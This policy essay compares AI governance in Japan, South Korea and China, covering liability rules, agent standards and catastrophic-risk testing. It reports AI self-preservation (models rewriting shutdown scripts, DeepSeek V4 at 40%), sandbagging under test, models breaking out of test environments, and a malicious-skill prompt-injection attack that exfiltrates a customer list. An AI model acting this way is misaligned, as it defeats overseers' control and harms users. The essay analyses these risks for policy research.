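Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, puts adoption and research first. It created a headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance, but it has no fines. One reason for the law was slow adoption of AI in Japan. A government survey found that about 27% of people had used generative AI by the 2024 financial year, and the cabinet's basic plan of December 2025 sets an eventual target of 80%. Japan has had an AI safety institute since February 2024. Much of the institute's work consists of guides for companies on how to evaluate AI systems and attack them to find weaknesses, which is mainly reliability work.

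South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring, must manage its risks and arrange human supervision. Companies must also tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label realistic fakes. The law's implementing decree sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Developers of models that exceed it and meet further conditions must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to incidents. When the law took effect, officials said no model yet met all the conditions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

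### Which explanation fits each case

Japan and South Korea come close to differing only in strategy, which is the comparison needed to estimate s, the effect of strategy, in the simple model of safety work, Y = k + sS + pP + cC. Both are democracies (P = 1), and neither had a developer at the frontier when it passed its law (C = 0). South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers and is paying domestic companies to build foundation models, so we can give it S = 1. Japan has put more weight on use (S = 0). The model then predicts k + p for Japan and k + s + p for South Korea, a difference of s. South Korea has a legal duty for very large models and Japan has none, so s seems to be positive.

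The difference is small in practice if no model meets the Korean conditions. Japan also subsidises its own model developers, so S = 0 exaggerates the contrast. Korean officials may simply have copied the threshold from President Biden's 2023 order, which used the same figure of 10²⁶.

| | Adoption policy | Main safety instrument | Safety work it mostly supports | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
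| Singapore | Tax breaks, grants and four sector missions | Voluntary testing of applications, guidance on agents | Reliability | Strategy, except for its role in catastrophic-risk research |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Labels and three-hour removal orders | Content control | Political system for removals, strategy for labels |
| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan | AI Security Institute | Catastrophic risk | Political system, with some help from capability |
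| EU | Apply AI strategy | AI Act and code of practice | Reliability (mostly delayed) and catastrophic risk | Political system |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act and basic plan | Voluntary guidance | Reliability | Strategy |
| South Korea | National model project and AI Basic Act | Duties for high-impact AI, compute threshold | Mostly reliability | Strategy, weakly |

Mass deployment does seem to lead to limited content control. Governments with very different politics have acted against sexual deepfakes, unlabelled fakes and harm to children, and American states have regulated chatbots for similar reasons. These harms have identifiable victims, who complain. Limits on political speech instead roughly match how much each government controlled speech before generative AI existed. They are strongest in China, present in Singapore and India, and much weaker in the other four.

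The conclusions about Britain and the EU are less certain. They assume that catastrophic-risk work grows where independent experts can press for it, but India and Japan also have independent experts, and neither has built anything comparable to the British institute. Money, a large market and a leading laboratory nearby probably matter too. With only two positive cases, we cannot tell which of these factors was responsible.

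### The UN dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor an institute that can test one's models. They put their views on record at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, meaning help with things such as skills, infrastructure and institutions, while most other groups put safety first.

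These submissions seem to offer only limited support for the strategy explanation worldwide, although governments that want to deploy AI did ask for the means to do it. The UN has 193 member states, so governments sent at most about one submission in eight, unless some wrote more than once. The other groups chose to take part, and people who worry about AI are more likely to write to the UN about it. "Safety" is also broad enough to cover the concerns of both a children's charity and a biosecurity laboratory.

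Poorer countries care about safety too. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the largest share, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A poor country also does not have to choose between building capacity and working on safety. A health ministry without engineers cannot check whether a diagnostic system works on its own patients, so training those engineers builds capacity and makes reliability work possible. The co-chairs' summary partly supported this view, noting that countries need capacity as well as access, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

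Ten days after the dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* added Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. No major Western democracy signed, but Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, so a shared political system cannot be the only reason countries signed.

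China mostly offered them capacity. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa. Graylin and colleagues set out two interpretations. One is that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. The other is that the new body complements a fund that the UN secretary-general has proposed for skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what the body will do. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers or help with technical standards.

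Sceptics also fear that such cooperation will spread China's content controls. None of the programmes Xi announced requires members to censor chatbots, but a government that adopts a Chinese model for its price could import some of those controls without passing any rule of its own. Yao reports that a Malaysian company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and that Malaysia's national AI platform has adapted models from Z.ai.

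## Making deployed AI reliable

If strategy sets safety priorities, China's push to spread AI should have its clearest effect on reliability work. China has written separate AI plans for individual sectors, so we can check what it asks of the companies that install AI. We can also look for reliability work in the United States, where companies have put some AI into wide use without a national adoption target.

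### Factories and the energy industry

China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies published their plan for AI in manufacturing in January 2026. By 2027 they want 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses of AI for other firms to copy. None of the targets concerns accuracy, and the plan sets no maximum error rate for any use.

An appendix gives manufacturers more specific advice on checking a system. MIIT tells them to choose their measures of success before they choose a model. On a production line, these include the share of products that pass inspection, the share of faults the system misses, and the rate of false alarms. For maintenance, the main measure is how accurately the system predicts breakdowns. The manufacturer should then try the model out in its real production environment, and later assess its accuracy, speed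 and stability at regular intervals. MIIT also "encourages" regular tests for hallucination, accuracy and robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change or someone tampers with its inputs.

A good reason to let each factory set its own error rates, instead of setting a single national rule, is that missed defects matter more in some products than in others. Suppose a camera checks 10,000 parts, of which 100 are cracked. On a sensitive setting, it misses 2 cracked parts and rejects 300 sound ones, while on a less sensitive setting it misses 10 and rejects 50. A company that makes brake discs would choose the first setting, and one that makes plastic buckets would probably choose the second.

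The plan doesn't require factories to keep someone ready to take over when a model fails, and this omission is harder to defend. MIIT does recommend that companies start with AI in management and design and bring it into production later. This order is cautious because a person usually sees a design before anyone builds it, so an early mistake is easier to catch. But MIIT also wants machine tools and industrial robots to make and carry out more decisions themselves, and factories will need a human fallback for those much more than for design software.

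The NDRC and the National Energy Administration have a similar plan for energy, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). They want AI to predict equipment failures, match renewable power to demand, and replace people in dangerous jobs in coal mines and on offshore drilling platforms. In the mines, AI is itself a safety measure, even if the robots sometimes break down, because it exposes fewer miners to danger.

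The energy plan's targets for 2027 include at least ten demonstration projects, 100 new or improved technical standards, and at least five specialised large models in industries such as power grids, coal, and oil and gas. The standards might contain strict requirements, such as when a grid operator must overrule a model, but a target for the number of standards gives officials a reason to write them whether or not they are strict. None of the plan's headline targets is an accuracy rate or a limit on failures.

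Both plans grew out of AI Plus and address reliability, as the strategy explanation predicts. They set numerical targets for adoption, but their provisions on reliability are mostly advice, so an official who gets 1,000 agents into factories has met the target even if many of them work badly.

### The ministry's benchmark and CAICT's tests

MIIT is also preparing a test of the models themselves. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that one of the ministry's research centres invited companies and experts in July 2026 to help build a safety benchmark. It will cover content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human review with stress tests and fuzzing, a method that feeds a system large numbers of strange inputs to find what makes it fail. They will look for hallucinations,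 data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

The benchmark will include 31 risks in five categories. TC260's standard for public chatbots also has 31 risks in five categories, so the research centre has probably reused that list. If it has, the overall score will partly measure political obedience, and a factory owner will need the separate results for robustness or hallucination to learn anything useful.

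CAICT, the state research institute, has tested models since 2024. ChinAI describes CAICT's July 2025 results on how safe 15 models were when writing code. Nine of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". Almost three-quarters were therefore at medium risk or worse, and companies were already using AI heavily for coding.

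CAICT's November 2025 report also described different kinds of failures. One Chinese reasoning model gave harmful output three times as often when testers tried to induce it. In a joint test with the technology company Ant Group, 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new kind of "content security risk", so it belongs under content control. Researchers at Peking University found a clearer reliability fault in R1, which could reason without stopping when given the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" or random characters. This could lose money for a business that pays for each word a model generates, and an attacker could use it to tie up the business's service.

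CAICT kept most of the reported results anonymous. Developers can still use them to fix their own models, but a hospital choosing between two models cannot tell which one did worse. For the 2026 round, CAICT planned to test registered models in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise results. The round includes tests of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to develop models. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect a bad grade can decline to register.

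### China's rules for agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot with the same error rate, because its mistakes are actions. When OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings about it. TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises the report, which identifies 11 threats to four abilities of an agent: perception, planning, memory and action. Most are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another.

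TC260 proposed eight new standards in the report and prioritized six of them for the next one to two years. They cover subjects such as security testing, connections between agents, and groups of agents that work together. The first on the list is a basic security framework that the others could build on.

In May 2026 the government followed with joint guidelines, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents, which appear in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026). The guidelines' title pairs control ("Standardized Application") with promotion ("Innovative Development"), as AI Plus does.

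TC260 returned to the subject in September with its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which divides the risks of agents into four groups. An agent may have too much access, or someone may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand what its user wants, or an attacker may redirect it towards another goal. Its tools may be faulty or malicious. Its memory may leak or contain false information. The framework includes an appendix on managing these risks, and treats robots separately because their errors can injure people. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes the law professor Wen Yuheng as saying that the framework is not mandatory but regulators may follow it when overseeing AI products.

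Malicious tools are one threat that needs several defences. Agents can gain new abilities from "skills", packages that contain written instructions and small programs. Suppose a company installs a skill advertised as a way to format invoices, but one of its programs also copies the customer list to an outside server. In the instructions, running that program looks like an ordinary setup step.

Researchers automated this kind of attack in a system called SkillJect, which succeeded 95% of the time against four language models, compared with 11% for attacks that inserted the malicious command directly. The researchers concluded that current filters catch obviously malicious instructions but miss those that look like normal work. They recommend checking whether a skill's code does what its description says. In this case, that check would flag the invoice formatter because it has no reason to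 contact an outside server.

MIIT also advises manufacturers to filter an AI system's inputs and outputs and to run security checks on suppliers. TC260's agent report includes limits on an agent's behaviour and autonomy, and ways for people to intervene. Such limits could protect the customer list even if every filter failed. For attacks that succeed, researchers at Tianjin University built a system that detects an incident, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes a new rule against similar attacks. In their tests, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at detecting incidents, repairing the damage and removing the cause.

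The order of events supports the idea that deployment leads to reliability work. A product spread quickly, authorities issued warnings, and more systematic guidance came within months. But these defences may not be enough as agents improve. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour. A test that detects only obvious mistakes could therefore score the more dangerous agent higher.

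### Who pays when AI causes harm

Companies have another reason to prevent faults if courts can make them pay for the damage. On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article Opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes. China has no general AI law, so the court drew on existing laws such as the Civil Code, as it explained in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

The Opinion makes fault the default basis for liability. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article from the court's newspaper, says this applies unless a law specifically imposes liability without fault or presumes the defendant was at fault. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, for example, the harm alone does not make the provider liable. The victim can notify the provider, which becomes liable if it does not promptly take steps such as stopping the false output.

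Earlier, the provider had won China's first case over harm from an AI hallucination, but a court had held the provider liable in another case, in which AI made up a criminal charge, according to the newspaper's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026).

A company that is liable only when at fault can have too little reason to test. For example, an extra round of testing might cost 1 million yuan and prevent 3 million yuan of harm to other people. If judges do not consider that testing part of reasonable care, the company can skip it and pay nothing when the harm occurs. A company liable even without fault would have to pay the 3 million, so testing would save it 2 million.

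Physical products face a stricter rule. Under the Civil Code, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, and the Opinion explains how judges should identify AI products and their defects. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, finds that the standard becomes harsher when AI has a physical body, such as a robot's. Software agents stay under the fault rule, but according to the official commentary, developers and providers are expected to take more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous.

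The Opinion is more lenient toward open-source developers. Judges may excuse someone who gives away a code module and has openly explained its function and security risks. A factory that builds an inspection system from free code may therefore have no one to sue if the system fails. This gives the factory a stronger reason to test the system, though a small company may lack the engineers to test it properly.

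Members of the court's adjudication committee wanted judges to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, but many people feared that new rules would slow the industry. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, called this the most disputed issue in the drafting, according to *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (陈, 2026). He supports the fault rule because companies that have done nothing wrong don't have to pay, so they can keep innovating. His reasoning fits a deployment-first strategy well, but the strict rule for defective products does not, since China had it long before AI Plus.

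### Driver assistance in China

Many cars sold in China as "smart" have only driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. In some crashes, the system has switched itself off about a second before impact, returning control to the driver. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that second, and few people can take over and brake in time. The newspaper National Business Daily described the practice in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), whose title refers to passing the blame at the moment of danger.

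The Opinion makes it harder for the manufacturer to escape liability this way. If a defect in the car and a driver's mistake together cause harm, the victim can claim from the driver and from the manufacturer or seller. Under the Civil Code, each pays according to their share of responsibility, or equally if a court cannot determine the shares. Judges can also order the company to provide the system's complete records, as China's state broadcaster reported. Victims need these records because they have to prove the defect, and the company usually holds the evidence. Buyers can separately claim against a company that misled them about how automated the car was.

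Drivers remain responsible too. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a dangerous-driving case as guidance for other courts. Under that guidance, a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver.

Other Chinese authorities are also tightening the rules. A mandatory national safety standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, whereas the standard for chatbots is officially only a recommendation. In August 2026 the national legislature began considering a revision of the road traffic law. The draft would make the manufacturer or importer of a self-driving car responsible for the car's traffic violations in automated mode. Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules.

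### Waymo and the effect of deployment

Alphabet's Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

In its published method, Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault, and divides them by the miles its cars have driven. It calculates the rate for human drivers from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive. It then raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. Its earlier studies used a federal estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. If the new analysis uses the same estimate, dropping the correction would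 lower the 82% only to about 73%.

We know less about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles of average human driving. That is too few for a precise comparison, because rare harms take far more experience to measure than common ones.

A low crash rate also doesn't show that the cars can handle unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these failures would not appear in its injury-crash rate. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls,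 one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

This evidence doesn't show whose cars are safer. China's new rules mostly concern cars with a human driver, and a comparison with Baidu's driverless taxis would require the same calculation using Chinese crashes and mileage. But Waymo shows that deployment can produce reliability work in a frontier-first country without needing a federal adoption target, because the company needs regulators' permission and passengers' trust, and its cars' mistakes happen on public roads.

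The number of users can't be the whole explanation, because far more Americans use chatbots than driverless taxis, yet the country has no recall system for chatbots like the one for cars. Cars differ because their failures can kill bystanders and because regulators already had the power to take them off the road. California had rules for driverless cars by 2018, well before they were common, so its officials did not wait for mass complaints.

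China also treats sectors differently under one national strategy. MIIT only advises factories on how to test their AI, while carmakers will have to meet a mandatory standard. When an inspection camera fails, the factory that chose it bears much of the cost and can buy another. A faulty driver-assistance system can kill a pedestrian who had no say in its use. Two governments with different strategies have both adopted binding rules where a failure can easily kill a bystander.

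Strategy seems to matter more where there is no such pressure. MIIT wrote its advice on error rates and trial runs to get more manufacturers to use AI, but following it is voluntary, as is following Singapore's guidance on agents. These examples and the EU's delay of its high-risk rules suggest that a government promoting adoption may help with reliability but be reluctant to require it.

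## Catastrophic-risk work in China

China has official guidance on AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon or that resist being shut down, and it has research institutes that test for these dangers. In 2026, a few companies also began to restrict their own models. Officials can keep a chatbot off the market because of its answers about separatism, and from 2027 cars with driver assistance will have to meet a mandatory safety standard, but no equivalent controls are known for these more dangerous models. People who follow this work closely disagree about how significant it is.

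### Loss of control in TC260's frameworks

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first came out during the CAC's cybersecurity publicity week, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, and it already covered loss of control. TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how this scenario later changed.

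In the 2025 version, TC260 added a first step, in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources and seeks power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on content.

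The 2025 version also has five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Including scale of use makes sense for a country that is spreading AI through its economy. It is less helpful for catastrophic risks, because the most dangerous model may be an unreleased one that only a laboratory's own engineers use.

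TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026. A research centre of the CAC helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, TC260 describes a "self-accelerating" trend, already under way, in which models learn and improve themselves recursively. It says the question of whether humans can still foresee and control the technology's path needs "attention and vigilance". TC260 also calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risks.

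Engineers can test for some of the problems described in the 2026 text, though nobody knows how to test for self-awareness. TC260's list of ordinary model faults, which begins with hallucination, includes taking permissions without authorization, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing a user's instructions. TC260 supports the list with industry reports of models that edited or disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into a real outside system to raise their scores. TC260 doesn't name the models, but the break-in closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If it was the same incident, Chinese officials were again learning about catastrophic risks from American models, as they did after ChatGPT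 appeared.

The same document calls innovation and development in AI the "first priority" (第一要务). That sentence also gives development and safety equal weight and makes preventing risks TC260's starting point and goal, so an official could quote it in support of almost any decision. The document's list of anquan risks is just as broad. It includes both models that deceive their testers and other countries' export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

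### Guidance without legal force

None of the three frameworks is binding. In a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, the law professor who expects regulators to use the latest one as a yardstick, said that following it would also earn companies more trust from consumers and users. That may encourage companies to reduce hallucinations, which customers notice, but it is a weak incentive for catastrophic-risk work because customers can't tell whether a chatbot would help a terrorist.

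Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC prefers to keep its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The agency did not rush to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260's 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies don't explicitly address frontier risks.

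Guidance in China can still become something close to law. TC260's requirements for chatbots became a national standard within two years, one that companies can hardly ignore. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety, which could lead to similar standards for catastrophic risks. Zhou Bowen chairs the group. He is the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models. The vice-chairs include officials from CAICT and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

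At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's priorities, published a few days later, included agents, safety guardrails, human-like chatbots and personal data. Work on guardrails could help against catastrophic misuse, but most of these priorities concern products already in use.

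Regulators would also need the means to enforce a stricter rule. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China still had to build up routine professional testing of guardrails (the filters and other protections around a model), contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. If officials cannot yet test guardrails routinely, they would struggle to enforce a rule about biological weapons.

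### Xi's statement and CAICT's ranking

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. He also asked the authorities to pay close attention to intrinsic and derivative risks. Two months later, TC260 used almost the same words about human control in its third framework. A statement by Xi makes it easier for Chinese researchers to ask for money and for officials to work on the subject, but it does not specify what companies should test.

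Chinese officials don't all rank loss of control as a high priority. Before Xi spoke, CAICT had rated it medium-to-low because it was unlikely to happen soon. But priority should also depend on how severe the harm would be. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening this year and a cost of 10 trillion yuan has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 100 billion. CAICT could reply that working on defences now may do little good because they may not suit the systems that eventually cause the problem, but that argument weakens as models improve.

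CAICT, a Chinese state institute, ties its wider view of safety closely to adoption, which matches the strategy explanation. In the preface to its 2025 report on AI safety governance, CAICT cites AI Plus and describes a "flywheel" in which innovation and application drive each other. It argues that industry can develop well only with a "safety core" inside the flywheel.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing about AI. It distinguishes between a system that stops working according to its rules or its owner's wishes and one that people can no longer manage. A driverless taxi that stalls at a junction is out of control only in the first sense, because a technician can still tow it away. Only the second sense matches what this field usually means by catastrophic risk. Official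 texts that mention loss of control, such as the May 2026 guidelines on agents, may therefore be about ordinary malfunctions.

Chinese officials also worry about catastrophe caused by other countries' models. On September 13, 2026, the day before TC260 released its third framework, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. This fear gives him a reason to want better network defences, but no particular reason to ask DeepSeek or Moonshot to test their own models for the same abilities. An official white paper on arms control was similarly selective. It flagged the use of AI with dual-use chemicals but not other AI-driven risks from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

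### Red lines and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the most detailed Chinese method for deciding when a model is too dangerous, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, now in its second version, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

The framework sets red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) explains that models below the yellow lines need only basic testing, while those above them need stricter checks and safety procedures. The paper presents yellow lines as an extension of existing policies such as Anthropic's, so part of the Chinese method comes from American work. The "45°" in the title refers to a line on a graph along which capability and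 safety rise together.

Evaluators use these lines to place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapted the zones for models that anyone can download. Tse and Galeev work at Concordia AI, and some of their co-authors work at Z.ai.

| Zone | General rule | Rule for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy normally and keep monitoring | Publish the weights with documentation |
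| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first |
| Red | Suspend development or deployment | Suspend or postpone the release |

The same ability can put an open-weight model in a higher zone than a model that only its developer runs. Suppose a model can help a beginner work out why a laboratory procedure with a virus keeps failing. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can block such questions and close the accounts of people who keep asking. If it publishes the weights, a skilled team can remove the safeguards and pass the altered copy to people who could not have made one.

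The danger a model poses also depends on society's defences. If every company that sells synthetic DNA checks orders for dangerous sequences, a beginner with good advice may still not get the material. Tse and colleagues therefore consider a model's abilities, its setting and the people who might misuse it, and count the model as crossing the threshold when the resulting danger exceeds what society can withstand.

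They recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a formula, which is sensible given how little anyone can measure here. But two careful evaluators could place the same model in different zones, and a developer that wants to publish its weights, as Z.ai does, has a commercial reason to prefer the lower-risk zone.

In its first results, published in 2025, the Shanghai laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the lower yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed it for cyberattacks or for AI research without human control. These results offer reassurance only about the models of that time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the laboratory's February update, added more complex cyberattacks and tests of whether newly released models can persuade other models. The laboratory also studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for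 the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. The update covered five areas, which did not include biological or chemical weapons.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI also runs a platform that regularly compares Chinese and foreign models, using benchmarks, attempts to get around safeguards, and data analysis. It gives each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In an early set of results, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest index recorded so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

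A 50% rise in a risk index does not mean that a disaster is 50% more likely. The index must reflect safeguards as well as capability, because OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every area even though they were among the most capable. Indices for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families spiked early for some risks and then fell, so Chinese developers could evidently reduce measured risk while their models were improving.

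The 2026 results were less encouraging. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that jump might come from changes in the tests, since a second version of the platform had replaced the first on July 19. The difference between misuse and loss of control is harder to attribute to the tests. It is what we would expect if companies respond to harms they can already see, because people try to misuse chatbots every day, while no company has received customer complaints about losing control of a model.

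Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) also counted research papers, finding nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month over six months, or about 90 in all. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. The subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing whether they seek power. The count is old, and a new edition of the survey came out in July 2026, but even the 2024 figure shows that Chinese safety research is more than a few speeches and policy documents. The count is weaker evidence about companies, because developers may never run the tests that universities publish.

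### An outside test of DeepSeek

In November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a detailed evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek. According to the report, Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. DeepSeek was still a paying client, and an evaluator may hope for more work. But the published findings are unflattering enough to suggest that DeepSeek did not simply pay for a favorable assessment.

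The testers compared DeepSeek's model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. They examined cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, each with and without added guardrails. In all five areas, DeepSeek's model had less dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not independently carry out a complete attack on a live target. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help troubleshoot laboratory work.

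The model's safeguards were the weaker part. When attackers adjusted their prompts to get past refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Added guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology. But whoever downloads the model has to add these guardrails, and someone who intends to misuse it will leave them out.

In the test for loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. TC260's 2026 list includes this behaviour, and the test found it in a Chinese model. The 40% figure may not reflect real use, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. A model that knows this may behave better than it otherwise would, or may treat the shutdown as part of a game. Concordia AI also found that the model had little ability to copy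 or improve itself or to act covertly for long, so it is still far from being able to escape.

The assessment does not meet the standard that Concordia AI set for open-weight models in the same month. Tse and colleagues say that testers must retrain such a model to find out what an attacker could get out of it, and that auditors should have full access to its weights. The DeepSeek assessment used only the online interface, without access to the model's weights. It therefore shows the least that a determined attacker could do, and probably understates the risk. It also came out more than three months after August 13, the date the model's name suggests, which was too late to inform a decision about release unless DeepSeek saw results earlier.

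### What Chinese laboratories do

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and that the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up some hacking ability for safety but still released a model much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

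Filtering dangerous material out of training data makes sense for a company that publishes its weights. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist later tampering much better than models given safeguards after training. Some methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge fail after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. However, an agent that can search the web may still find the filtered information there.

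The timing fits the capability explanation well, since a developer has much more reason to worry about a model that might score over 90% on a hacking test than about one that scores 33%. But foreign attention had also grown. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had got around the controls of a test environment, so Moonshot may have been protecting its reputation abroad.

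Citing dual-use risks, meaning abilities that serve both defenders and attackers, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages rather than changing what the model knew. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was more cautious than publishing everything on the first day, because a company can withdraw an online service but cannot recall downloaded weights. However, Z.ai staff helped write the framework that presents the release as a good example. Evidence of whether the partners could have stopped the release would settle its value.

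Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had created a new safety department. The department gives safety staff a manager and probably a budget, but they may spend most of their time on answers to political questions and the protection of minors, given the company's history of trouble over content. The number of people who test for dangerous capabilities would be a better measure of its work on catastrophic risk than the department's name.

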